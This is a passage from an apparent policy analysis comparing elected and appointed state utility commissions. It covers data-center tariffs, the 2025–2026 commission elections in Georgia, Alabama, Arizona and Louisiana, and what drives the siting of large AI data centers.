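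Alabama, Mississippi, Montana, North Dakota and Oklahoma elect their commissions and have no entry. Their households may still be protected, since a commission can put the same terms into an individual contract. Montana's regulators have been using an existing proceeding to question utilities about data centers.

### Other explanations

Even if the two groups of commissions clearly differed, elections might not be the reason. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so its 85% minimum mostly protects other customers from the cost of unused lines. Georgia Power also builds plants, so far more money is at risk. Virginia, Kentucky and Missouri are better matches for Georgia than Ohio is, because their utilities own plants and their commissions are appointed. Kentucky's commission approved 15-year contracts with an 80% minimum in February 2026. Missouri's commission approved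 12-year contracts for Ameren in November 2025, with collateral equal to two years of minimum bills.

These states publish the terms that Georgia leaves to contracts, so ownership of power plants can't explain Georgia's secrecy, but competition might. Georgia law lets some large new customers choose their supplier, and Georgia Power may not want rival cooperatives and city utilities to know its prices. Georgia Power would have this reason even if the governor appointed the commission.

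The effect of party is harder to separate from the effect of elections because all nine elected commissions had Republican majorities in 2025. Georgia's had no Democrats. Ohio and Indiana, which have appointed commissions and Republican governors, are therefore fairer comparisons with Georgia than Oregon or Minnesota. Ohio and Indiana adopted strict published tariffs, so Republican control alone doesn't lead to Georgia's approach. Governors of both parties have also supported strict rules in states with appointed commissions. In 2025, Oregon's Democratic governor and Missouri's Republican governor signed laws to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills.

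Comparing neighboring states, a rough way to account for region, makes the elected commissions look better. Florida's appointed commission approved its first tariffs for large data centers in January 2026, a year after Georgia's rules. In North Carolina, a governor's task force was still recommending a tariff in February 2026. In the Southwest, Arizona's inquiry had produced no statewide tariff by April 2026, but New Mexico had none either, and Colorado's commission didn't expect to adopt one until late that year.

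State legislatures may explain more. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) lists five key laws on rates for large customers, from Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho, all of which have appointed commissions. Oregon's law, for instance, requires the commission to create a separate class for data centers, with contracts of at least 10 years. Some of the strictness of appointed commissions therefore comes from elected legislators. Legislation can't explain all of it, because the Ohio and Indiana tariffs began as proposals from utilities.

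Legislators in states with elected commissions have done less. A Georgia bill to protect households from data center costs died in the state senate, and Arizona's senate rejected an amendment that would have made large customers pay for grid upgrades. Perhaps legislators are happy to leave an awkward subject to commissioners who also answer to voters. Louisiana's constitution makes the commission independent of the legislature, and regulators there say this independence helps them make their own arrangements.

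Elected and appointed commissions probably treat data centers similarly mainly because tariff terms are copied from state to state. CoBank's *The state of large load rate design* describes a standard type of tariff that utilities can use as a "repeatable default blueprint". Some terms match in detail. In Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff, a customer gets easier collateral terms if it has ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, or cash worth ten times the collateral, or both. A failed Maryland bill had the same test and the same four-step ramp as Ohio's tariff.

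Utilities as well as commissions spread these terms. AEP Ohio and Indiana Michigan Power are both subsidiaries of American Electric Power. Another subsidiary has asked the Texas commission to approve a standard contract based on one it made with Amazon for northwest Louisiana and Texas. The terms sometimes become less strict as they spread. Pennsylvania's commission considered the 12-year contracts used in Ohio, Indiana and West Virginia but proposed a minimum of five years.

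If commissions copy their tariffs from one another, the tariffs are weak evidence of what elected and appointed regulators would each prefer. Their preferences are more likely to show in decisions they can't copy, such as how much new supply to approve, what price to accept in a special contract and how much of the contract to publish.

### Capture or a bet on lower rates

Georgia's approval of so much new supply could mean that Georgia Power has captured the commission. The utility's shareholders gain from a building program this large, and the commission approved it before enough customers had signed contracts. The OpenAI contract is secret. Energy companies are also major donors in commission races. Commissioner Alicia Johnson, who took office in 2026 after campaigning on data centers, told Time magazine, "I don't want to pay for some billionaire's server farm."

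The commissioners may instead have been betting that data centers would lower households' rates. Chairman Jason Shaw also cites economic development and national security, and says Georgia is making sure everyday consumers don't pay the extra costs.

Georgia Power's three-year financial backstop fits the second reading better, because a captured commission would have little reason to demand one. But three years is a short guarantee for plants that should run for decades, and a utility eager for approval might consider it a small concession.

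Households could lose their expected saving of $8.50 a month, or $102 a year, even if most of the new customers arrive. At the worked example's cost of $300,000 per megawatt a year, 1,000 megawatts without a buyer would cost $300 million a year, or about $107 for each of Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers. A typical household would pay less than this average because businesses use more power, so the saving could disappear if 1,000 or 2,000 of the 7,900 megawatts went unsold.

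The Louisiana case looks less like regulatory capture if data center customers really do finance everything. But the utility also gains from that arrangement, so its support for strict terms isn't evidence that the commission resisted the utility. A commission can side with households against data centers and still allow the utility a generous profit.

Appointed commissions have also made big approvals. Michigan's appointed commission approved contracts for a major data center in December 2025, before the utility, DTE Electric, had a general tariff for large customers. The commission attached conditions to protect other customers and told DTE to propose such a tariff within 90 days. If an elected commission had done this, it would probably be suspected of capture, as Georgia's has been.

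If demand falls short, it will be easier to tell whether a commission was captured or made a reasonable bet. Georgia's commission can still reverse its approval, which a captured commission would be reluctant to do. Commissions in other states can be judged by whether they collect exit fees in full or let departing customers negotiate them down. Utility Dive reports that experts consider it too soon to know whether the tariffs work as intended, and no state has yet been through a complete contract. Most commissioners serve four to six years and the contracts last 10 to 15, so many of those who approved them will have left office before the results are known.

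## What the commission elections of 2025 and 2026 show

Between November 2025 and November 2026, voters in Georgia, Alabama and Arizona removed at least five sitting utility commissioners. Power bills and data centers were issues in all three states. The results show that elected commissioners can lose their jobs, but their effect on how commissions treat data centers is mostly unknown, because Georgia's new majority doesn't take office until January 2027 and control of the other commissions has not changed in the same way.

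### Georgia in 2025: a vote on power bills

In November 2025, Georgians elected commissioners for the first time since 2020, filling two seats whose elections a federal judge had delayed three years earlier, according to Axios' *2025 elections* (2025). Democrat Peter Hubbard, a green energy advocate, beat Fitz Johnson. Democrat Alicia Johnson, a health care consultant, beat Tim Echols, who had served since 2011. Each winner got nearly 63% of the vote. No incumbent commissioner had lost in Georgia since 2006, according to PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners Amid Growing Frustration*.

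The campaign was mainly about electricity bills. The commission had approved six rate increases in about three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill. By the time of the vote, a typical Georgia Power customer was paying more than $175 a month. Amy (2025), in *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out*, attributes the increases to natural gas costs and construction projects, including two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. The costs that angered the voters who removed the two Republicans therefore came mostly from sources other than data centers.

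Republicans called the result a fluke. The commission seats were the only statewide races on the ballot, turnout was 30% of that in the previous year's presidential election, and city elections brought Democrats in Atlanta to the polls. But turnout in Atlanta doesn't explain why the Democrats also won Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta that Donald Trump had carried by 62% to 37%.

Hubbard's first term lasted only a year, and he faced Fitz Johnson again in November 2026. The rematch gives a rough idea of how much turnout mattered.

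| | Hubbard | Johnson | Hubbard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 982,157 | 578,476 | 62.9% |
| November 2026 | 2,340,871 | 1,809,600 | 56.4% |
| Additional votes in 2026 | 1,358,714 | 1,231,124 | 52.5% |

If everyone who voted in 2025 voted the same way in 2026, Hubbard won only about 52% of the additional voters. The Republicans were partly right, because the small electorate of 2025 was unusually favorable to him. But he also won with the large electorate of 2026, which was a very good year for Democrats.

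### Georgia in 2026: electricity or the national swing?

On the same day, Democrat Shelia Edwards won an open seat against Republican Josh Tolbert, an engineer, with 55.3% of the vote. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027, their first majority in about 30 years.

Data centers were a bigger issue in 2026 than in 2025. *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Democrats campaigned on high bills, clean energy and stricter scrutiny of data center contracts. Both candidates in the Republican runoff, Tolbert and Bobby Mehan, said the commission could do more to protect households and small businesses from data center costs, according to WABE's *Tolbert wins Republican nomination for Georgia Public Service Commission seat* (2026).

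Besley and Coate's model predicts this result for a separate election, with both parties offering a pro-consumer candidate. But a candidate may not vote in office as his statements suggest. Pro-industry groups supported Tolbert with more than $3 million (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*), and they presumably expected him to be easier on Georgia Power than Edwards would be.

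In 2026, climate groups raised more than $2 million for the Democratic candidates, and outside spending on the two races exceeded $5 million. In 2025, environmental groups spent more than $3 million to elect Hubbard and Alicia Johnson. The industry's favorite lost in 2026 despite the money behind him, but Republicans lost every statewide race in Georgia that day, so his defeat doesn't show that money is useless in these races. The sums are also small compared with what is at stake. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, earned $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $20 million a day.

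Democrats won all ten races for statewide office in Georgia, most of which had nothing to do with electricity. If power bills gave the Democratic commission candidates an extra advantage, those candidates should have done better than the rest of the ticket.

| Georgia races, November 2026 | Democratic share |
|---|---|
| Commission, Hubbard (Democratic incumbent) | 56.4% |
| Commission, Edwards (no incumbent) | 55.3% |
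| Average of four other state offices with no incumbent running | 55.4% |
| Average of four state offices with a Republican incumbent | 54.4% |
| US Senate (Democratic incumbent) | 59.0% |

Edwards did about as well as Democrats in the other open races. Hubbard did a point better, but he was an incumbent. Judging by these figures, Democrats would probably have won the commission even if voters had not cared about electricity.

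Concerns about electricity bills and data centers may still have helped the whole Democratic ticket. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the governorship, campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers. If so, voters were also expressing their views on data centers in the governor's race, which Besley and Coate assume they don't do.

### Alabama: incumbents lose to other Republicans

Alabama's Republican primaries are a cleaner test because a swing between parties can't explain their results. Both incumbents on the ballot lost. Matt Gentry, a county sheriff, beat Jeremy Oden in May. Former state auditor Jim Zeigler beat Chris Beeker in the June runoff for the other seat, during a statewide debate over utility rates, according to Knowles (2026) in *Zeigler defeats Beeker, wins Republican nomination for PSC Place 2*. Zeigler calls himself an "AI Watchman" and campaigned partly on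 opposition to data centers, according to Hedgepeth (2026) in *Alabama’s Self-Proclaimed ‘AI Watchman’ Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner*. He first served on the commission almost 50 years ago.

Zeigler's win is the clearest case of a candidate who opposed data centers beating a sitting regulator of his own party. Zeigler was already a familiar politician, so his win doesn't necessarily mean that voters had studied the incumbent's record. In a December 2025 poll on the other race, 15% of likely voters supported Gentry, 9% supported Oden and 76% were undecided. By mid-May, Oden had raised about $767,000 to Gentry's $632,000, but Gentry had spent more.

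*Alabama Dems hope to turn midterm gains into lasting support* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Alabama's Democrats lost statewide in November. Zeigler should therefore take his seat in January. The Republican won the other seat by 55% to 45%. That race was competitive by Alabama's standards. In 2024, the Republican candidate for commission president won 97% of the vote with no opponent on the ballot.

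However, Zeigler, an opponent of data centers, will have little power because the legislature recently gave the governor effective control of the commission. He and Gentry will have two of the seven votes on the enlarged commission, and the governor's appointees will have the other five. Governor Kay Ivey had named the four new members by the day after the runoff.

The sponsors of the failed bill to abolish the elections could point out that every serving commissioner had first taken office by appointment, which made the elections look like a formality. The primaries weakened that argument within months, because both appointees who faced voters lost. Those losses also give Alabama politicians who dislike unpredictable regulators a stronger motive to try again to abolish the elections.

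### Arizona and Louisiana

In Arizona, Democrats Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill beat Commissioner Kevin Thompson and state representative Ralph Heap, ending all-Republican control of the commission. *Corporation Commission race draws unusual attention over utility costs and data centers* (Priest, 2026) describes a campaign in which electricity mattered more than usual. Bills had gone up 52% in five years at Arizona Public Service and 10% at Tucson Electric Power, according to Heatmap News' *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona’s Power Bills* (2026). Republicans still hold three of the five seats, and Democrats could take the majority in 2028.

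The issue of electricity doesn't seem to have given Arizona's Democrats an extra advantage either. Democratic governor Katie Hobbs won by 13 points, while the commission races were close enough that the Republicans didn't concede for two days. Thompson lost even though he had started the commission's inquiry into what data centers should pay. *Freedom Caucus on cusp of primary victory in Arizona utility board race* (Plautz, 2026) reports that Heap, an advocate for coal power, had apparently ousted a more centrist Republican in the July primary. It would be hard to interpret these results as a single message from voters about data centers.

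In Louisiana, by contrast, Stephanie Hilferty and John Atkins won the two seats on the ballot, and the Republican majority grew from 3–2 to 4–1. They will join the commission during a rush of data center approvals (McEwen and Tesfaye, 2026, *Louisiana PSC election results*). In Oklahoma, Republican Brad Boles won an open seat with 58% of the vote. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports Democratic victories in some Republican-leaning states and millions of dollars in outside spending, but the party in control of the regulator didn't lose everywhere.

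### Promises and decisions in Georgia

Georgia is the only state where these elections changed which party controls the commission. Some of the changes that people might credit to the elections happened before them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Two commission elections are due, but the court case delays them |
| 2023–2025 | The commission approves six increases in bills |
| February 2025 | Georgia schedules elections for November |
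| July 2025 | The commission freezes base rates for three years |
| November 2025 | Two Republican commissioners lose |
| Late 2025 | The outgoing commission approves new supply, mostly for data centers |
| Early 2026 | The two new Democrats fail to get that approval reconsidered |
| Summer 2026 | Georgia Power lowers bills |
| August 2026 | Georgia Power announces its OpenAI contract |
| November 2026 | Democrats win a majority |
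| January 2027 | The new majority takes office |

Since November 2026, the Democrats have announced plans but no decisions. Hubbard wants to begin with an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why bills are high and how customers could save money. He and his colleagues also plan to look more closely at Georgia Power's requests to build plants and change rates, according to Fortune.

The decisions so far have favored data centers. After voters rejected two of its members, the old commission still approved about 7,900 megawatts for new large customers. Hubbard and Alicia Johnson then tried to have the approval reconsidered and lost, because Republicans held the other three seats. The OpenAI data center near Savannah will need an estimated 3,200 megawatts (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*), or about 40% of the approved amount.

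The new majority can't simply undo all this. In 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026), a commissioner acknowledged that earlier decisions would be difficult to reverse, particularly those about Vogtle, whose reactors are already finished. A plant that Georgia Power hasn't started building is easier to reconsider, and a signed contract falls somewhere in between. The longer a commission waits, the more of its predecessor's plans are built and become harder to reverse.

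But Hubbard and Edwards have six-year terms, and Alicia Johnson's term runs until 2030. Unless one of them leaves early, Democrats will still hold the majority when the rate freeze ends after 2028. The rate case that follows will be a much better test of the new majority than its first months, because the commissioners will have to decide how much of the cost of the new plants to assign to data centers.

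Southern Company hasn't scaled back its investment plans. Two days after the 2026 election, its chief financial officer told investors that the company's five-year investment plan could grow from $85 billion to $100 billion if its utilities build the new power plants they are now seeking bids for. Chief executive Chris Womack described the company's rate freezes and the benefits of growth for existing customers as "a strong platform to stand on". Southern would be unlikely to advertise plans for more plants if it expected the new commission to disallow them, although executives have every reason to sound confident on an earnings call.

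### Did Georgia's commissioners respond to voters?

The years when Georgia held no commission elections offer the best evidence that elections restrain regulators. Fitz Johnson, whom the governor appointed in 2021, served four years before facing voters. Edwards won the Democratic nomination to run for his seat in 2022, but the general election never took place (AJC, *Shelia Edwards wins Democratic PSC primary as GOP contest heads to runoff*, 2026). All six bill increases came during this gap. The commission froze base rates five months after Georgia scheduled new elections and four months before the vote.

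This is the pattern one would expect if commissioners feared voters. A comparison of decisions before and after November 2025 would not show it, because an approaching election can change a regulator's behavior as much as the result can. The dip in prices that Boylan found in years with elections for governor is similar, though much smaller.

The timing has other explanations. The costs of Vogtle and of expensive natural gas came due in those years, and even a commission that faced regular elections would have had to let Georgia Power recover at least some of them. The freeze also wasn't unique. Alabama's legislature froze base rates too, and Mikie Sherrill promised a freeze in New Jersey, where voters don't elect the commission. Several kinds of politicians seem to have turned to freezes once bills became unpopular.

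If the freeze was meant to save the two Republicans' seats, it failed, and the lower bills of summer 2026 did not save them either. Voters still punished the earlier increases. A future commissioner could conclude that resisting an increase is safer than freezing rates at the end of a term.

An election can't restrain a commissioner who doesn't intend to run again. Tricia Pridemore last ran for her seat in 2018, and the legislature extended her term by two years. She gave up the seat to run for Congress, lost, and now works for a company that builds data centers, Sanders reports. This doesn't show that the prospect of a job influenced her votes, but if it did, regular elections would do little to prevent it.

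Georgia's statewide elections also give a vote to people who don't buy power from Georgia Power. Amy quotes a voter who gets her electricity from a cooperative but had "heard a lot of bad things" about the company. Such voters can help remove a commissioner, but they can't use their own bills to judge whether the replacement does better.

### Governors' races and the bundling argument

Besley and Coate argue that appointed regulators favor utilities because people choose a governor on other issues. This is harder to believe after recent campaigns for governor in three states that don't elect their electricity regulators. Candidates debated electricity prices in New Jersey and Virginia in 2025, according to Amy. In 2026, Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had vowed a data center freeze, according to a Fortune headline.

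Some candidates for governor went further on data centers than candidates for the commission did. In Georgia, Bottoms proposed a moratorium, while Hubbard and Edwards offered closer scrutiny of contracts and costs. This is partly because Georgia's commission doesn't approve the construction or location of data centers. Bottoms would probably need a new law to impose a moratorium, and Republicans kept a one-seat majority in the state senate.

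Appointment can also change a commission quickly. Indiana's governor named four of five commissioners within eight months. Georgia's voters will have replaced three of five by January 2027, but only after waiting five years for an election. A governor who worries about power bills can act without waiting for an election.

The other half of the bundling argument is that a separate election lets people vote on electricity alone. Georgia came closest to this in 2025, when no other statewide office was on the ballot, and the Democrats won by 25 points. In 2026, the Democratic commission candidates shared a ballot with the rest of their party and finished within about a point of Democrats running for comparable offices. A poll at the start of August found 20% of likely voters undecided about Hubbard's race, but almost as many people voted in it as in the race for governor. Many of the undecided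 voters probably followed the party label.

So the issues can become bundled again even if voters elect their regulators directly. Holding commission elections on a separate date would bring them closer to Besley and Coate's model, but far fewer people would vote. Georgia's commission races drew 1.6 million voters in 2025 and more than 4.1 million in 2026. Low turnout gives more influence to the best-organized groups, which were environmental groups in 2025 but could include the utility in another year.

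Recent campaigns for governor should narrow the gap between elected and appointed commissions, but perhaps only for a while. If bills stop rising, voters will probably go back to choosing governors on other issues, and appointed regulators will have more freedom to favor utilities. But commission elections would also get less attention, so elected commissioners would risk less by approving a generous contract.

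## Where data centers are built and how much the regulator explains

The ten states that elect utility commissioners have fewer data centers than their electricity use would suggest, although two of them, Georgia and Arizona, are among the country's leading markets. Neither fact is good evidence about the effect of elections, because a handful of states, and in some counts a single campus, determine the totals. Companies also seem to care much more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs.

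### Operating and planned data centers

There is no government database of data centers, and private estimates of their capacity differ by a factor of four. In *Charting the Data Center Development Roadmap in Key US States*, Maguire (2026) used figures from the energy data company Cleanview to put operating capacity at just under 15 gigawatts in January 2026, with about 150 more planned. By June, Cleanview listed 31 gigawatts operating and 332 planned. Companies can't have built 16 gigawatts in five months, so most of the increase must come from better coverage by Cleanview.

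S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts data centers' demand for grid power at 64.4 gigawatts in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) cites a federal estimate that they used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, which works out to an average of 22 gigawatts. The S&P figure must therefore be closer to their maximum demand than to their average use.

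Each state's share of the total is more reliable than the total, as long as a tracker misses about the same proportion of data centers in every state. The table combines Maguire's and S&P Global's figures with site counts from Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which uses a directory from February 2026.

| State | Commission | Operating sites | Planned sites | Planned capacity | Expected grid demand in 2026 |
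|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Appointed | 398 | 287 | 35 GW | 16.6 GW |
| Texas | Appointed | 296 | 170 | 27 GW | 13.5 GW |
| Ohio | Appointed | 166 | 57 | – | 5.3 GW |
| Arizona | Elected | 98 | 86 | – | – |
| Georgia | Elected | 94 | 141 | Over 3 GW | 4.1 GW |
| Pennsylvania | Appointed | 78 | 51 | 14 GW | – |
| Iowa | Appointed | 64 | 41 | – | 3.5 GW |
| Indiana | Appointed | 38 | 54 | – | 1.6 GW |
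| Louisiana | Elected | – | – | Over 3 GW | – |

Georgia and Arizona together have 6% of the country's operating sites and 15% of the planned ones, based on the Pew Research Center's regional totals. The other eight states that elect commissioners probably add three or four percentage points to the operating share. DC Hub's *Data Centers in United States*, an online directory, lists 123 sites in seven of them (all but Alabama), about as many as the 118 it lists in Georgia. So the ten states have about 10% of operating sites but account for roughly 16% of U.S. electricity sales.

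The share of planned data centers in states with elected regulators depends on whether one counts sites or capacity. Two of these states alone have 15% of planned sites, so the full group's share is probably at or above its share of electricity sales. Maguire's capacity figures give a lower share. He puts Arizona, New Mexico, Indiana and Utah at more than 25 gigawatts combined. If Arizona accounts for a quarter of that, Arizona, Georgia and Louisiana have about 12 of the 150 planned gigawatts, or 8%.

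Many planned data centers will never open. Maguire writes that some developers probably exaggerate their projects to gain leverage in zoning negotiations or qualify for local support. According to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, companies have delayed or canceled half of the 12 gigawatts planned for 2026. A state's share of planned data centers could therefore mostly reflect how easy it is to file an application there.

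### Data centers' share of each state's electricity

*Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) ranks the 48 contiguous states by the share of their electricity that data centers use, as estimated by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Unlike a count of sites, this measure does not give a small server building the same weight as a gigawatt campus. A state above the national figure of 4 to 5% has more data center demand than is proportional to its total electricity use.

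Four of the ten states with elected commissions (Georgia, North Dakota, Arizona and Nebraska) are above the national figure, as are ten of the 38 with appointed commissions. That is 40% of the elected group and 26% of the appointed group. Without Nebraska, whose commission doesn't set electric rates, the elected share is 33%. The elected group looks better here than in the site counts partly because this comparison gives North Dakota the same weight as Texas. EPRI also includes cryptocurrency mines, which could inflate the figure for a small state.

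Virginia, Texas, Georgia and Arizona have an outsized effect on any national comparison. When they are excluded, the other eight states with elected commissions have about 6% of the remaining operating sites and roughly 13% of the remaining electricity sales. Two of the eight, Louisiana and Mississippi, are among the five lowest states in Wilson's ranking. Someone who looked only at these eight states could easily conclude that elected commissions repel data centers, while someone who looked only at Georgia and Arizona could conclude that they attract them.

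The ranking will change quickly. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) estimates that the country had 35 to 44 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2024 and will have 56 to 132 by 2030. It lists Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania as states where large new capacity is appearing after a slow start. In its middle scenario, data centers use more than 20% of the electricity in each of eight states by 2030. Two of the eight, Arizona and Nebraska, elect their commissioners. The scenario assumes that companies complete every site now under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning (EPRI, *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026).

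Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) uses shipments of computing equipment instead of building plans to project that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. That is within EPRI's range of 9 to 17%. The two methods give reasonably similar estimates of how much computing is coming, but equipment shipments don't show which state will get it.

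### The largest AI sites

Most trackers don't separate AI data centers from the rest. Epoch AI does, and it follows 99 large AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Most are in the United States, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Because Nebraska is among the leaders, using the simple list of ten elected states could mislead.

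The next table lists the five largest operating sites and the five that will be largest once companies finish their current construction. The second list comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Operating site | State | Power | Site when complete | State | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |
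| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,925 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | 1,750 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 MW | Hyperion | Louisiana | 1,632 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW | Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,531 MW |

Each list has one site in a state with an elected commission. The Georgia site has 14% of the operating total, and the Louisiana site has 18% of the completed total. Both shares are close to the ten states' 16% share of electricity sales. The match may be luck, because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. Its coverage is also incomplete, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its sites accounted for about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026.

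Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026) ranks data center campuses of every kind. One of the ten largest operating campuses is in Georgia, and it has 10% of the ten campuses' combined capacity. One of the ten largest under construction is Meta's Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Cleanview puts Hyperion at 6,500 megawatts when fully built, four times Epoch AI's figure, which covers only computing equipment expected by 2028. Hyperion is the only one of the ten campuses under construction in a state with elected regulators, and it accounts for 22% of their combined capacity. Excluding the Virginia and Texas campuses raises that share to 36%.

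Such lists are weak evidence of whether the method of choosing commissioners affects where campuses are built. If the method had no effect, and every large campus had a 16% chance of going to one of the ten states, a list of ten campuses would have one or none in those states about half the time. It would have none 17% of the time, and only five or more would be clearly unusual. One in ten would therefore be unsurprising if elections had no effect, or if they had a moderate effect in either direction.

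### One cent against one year

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $88 million to its annual electricity bill. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year, including chips, so an extra cent raises the total by about 1%.

The estimate depends on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year, and one cent per kilowatt-hour is 0.7% of that. If they last seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and one cent is 1.3%. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips run at 71% of capacity, with 14% extra power for cooling and other equipment. On those assumptions, the site uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and one cent comes to $71 million. Electricity is a minor cost in all of these cases.

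If the finished site has to wait a year for power, the company saves about $0.6 billion on electricity but loses a year's use of everything else, which costs about $7.9 billion. This slightly overstates the loss, because an idle building wears out more slowly than an idle chip becomes obsolete, and the company could postpone some hiring and maintenance.

A company that expects the delay would put off buying the chips or install them elsewhere. The right-hand column of the table is for a company that has committed only a fifth of the $7.9 billion, which is an invented fraction.

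| | Chips bought and idle | One-fifth of costs committed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a one-year delay | $7.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Years of a one-cent discount needed to repay it | 90 | 18 |
| Delay that cancels a one-cent discount over 15 years | 2 months | 10 months |

Even in the cheaper case, a company should give up a one-cent discount for 15 years to get power a year sooner. The figures also leave out lost profit from selling computing, so delay probably costs more than they show.

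A commission could therefore affect location much more through its speed than through its rates. If it takes six months longer than another state's commission to approve a contract or power plant, the delay could cost a developer with idle chips about $4 billion. But this is true only if the commission is holding up the project, rather than a late turbine or transformer.

### What developers look for

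Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that access to power decides where companies build the largest AI sites, and that most other considerations matter far less. The Congressional Research Service reports that many developers take whichever source of electricity they can get fastest. These are observers' judgments, not surveys of developers, but the pattern of construction supports them. New sites are spreading to states with few existing data centers, and Blanford and colleagues think this is because developers are giving power and land higher priority, especially for training AI models.

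A company looking for two gigawatts of power has far fewer possible sites than one looking for 300 megawatts, whoever regulates the utility. Kim, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*, tested where a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 connection points could take a large new customer without risking overloads. Many points could take 300 megawatts, but only 193 could take one gigawatt of constant demand, and only 57 could take two. If the data center agreed to cut its use at peak times, those numbers rose to as many as 226 and 69. Because the grid is simulated, the exact counts don't apply to the real Texas grid.

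According to the same paper, developers can have a site ready in about two years, but major grid upgrades take five to ten. Kim and colleagues suggest that grid planners approve suitable locations in advance, which they estimate would cut the wait from five to eight years down to 12 to 18 months. That reduction would be worth far more to a developer than any plausible difference in rates between states.

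**Fiber.** Data centers need fast network connections, but an AI site doesn't need to be close to its users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Still, the highway study by Watten and colleagues suggests that fiber routes had some influence on where companies built from 2015 to 2024. The link between planned highways and data centers was fairly weak (an F-statistic of 7.8; researchers usually want at least 10), and most of that decade came before the rush to build gigawatt AI sites.

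**Taxes.** *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 36 states with laws that authorize tax incentives for data centers. These incentives can be worth more than cheap power. Epoch AI puts the construction and computing equipment of Stargate Abilene at $32 billion. If three-quarters of that is equipment, a 6% sales tax on it would cost $1.4 billion, slightly more than an extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost over 15 years, and the company would pay the tax again when it replaced the chips. But with so many states offering incentives, a tax break may do more to keep a state on a developer's list than to win the project.

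**Climate and water.** Heat and drought don't seem to keep data centers away. According to Maguire's figures, Arizona was one of only three states with more than two gigawatts operating in January 2026. Drawing on a meeting of experts and residents in Atlanta, Rogers and colleagues note that developers often choose land south of the city, where water supplies are too small to provide much for towns and industry. Developers can reduce a site's water use through its cooling system, but they can't do anything on the site to get a transmission line built faster.

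**Local opposition.** S&P Global cites an estimate by Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security firm, that opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of data center projects in 2025. The figure combines canceled projects with ones that lost only a few months, though by the delay calculation above, even a few months can be expensive. Counties and cities make most of the decisions that block or delay projects.

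Governors have intervened too. In July 2026 New York suspended state environmental permits for new data centers for up to a year, and in August the governor of Texas paused development pending an audit of projects waiting for a grid connection, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both states have appointed utility commissions, but the commissions did not order the pauses. Any comparison that includes late 2026 would have to account for the pauses. Otherwise a slowdown in Texas, the second-largest market, would make elected commissions look more attractive to developers than they are.

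### The missing links between elections and location

Elections can affect where data centers are built only if they change a commission's decisions and those decisions change where companies build. Researchers have studied some of these links much more than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Elections to rates | Decades of studies with mixed results |
| Elections to contract terms | Individual cases, with similar written rules in both groups |
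| Elections to speed of approval | A few cases and no systematic comparison |
| Rates to location | More growth in low-price states, for reasons that are unclear |
| Contract terms to location | Fewer requests in Ohio after strict terms, though many were speculative |
| Speed to location | Strong cost calculation and the pattern of new sites |
| Elections to location, directly | Hardly any |

Watten and colleagues found that states whose electricity prices stayed relatively low gained more data center capacity. Companies may have gone there for the cheap power, the data centers may have helped keep prices down, or the states may have had spare power plants that made electricity both cheap and quick to obtain. Maguire, however, found that household prices in the 15 states with the most planned capacity rose by an average of 16% from the start of 2024, compared with 10% nationally. Rising prices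 evidently haven't deterred developers, though data centers pay different rates from households.

The effect of elections on electricity rates has been studied most, but rates probably have only a weak influence on where data centers are built. The speed of regulatory approval probably has a strong influence, but nobody has established whether elected commissions are faster or slower than appointed ones. Louisiana's approval of a major project in under nine months looks fast, but determining whether elections had anything to do with it would require the same figure for dozens of projects in both groups of states, measured from the same starting point.

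An elected commissioner who fears voters might want more hearings before approving a billion-dollar plant, while one who campaigns on economic growth might approve it faster. The hold-up problem could also keep a utility from proposing the plant at all, and a study of approval times would not measure that effect.

### How to test the whole chain

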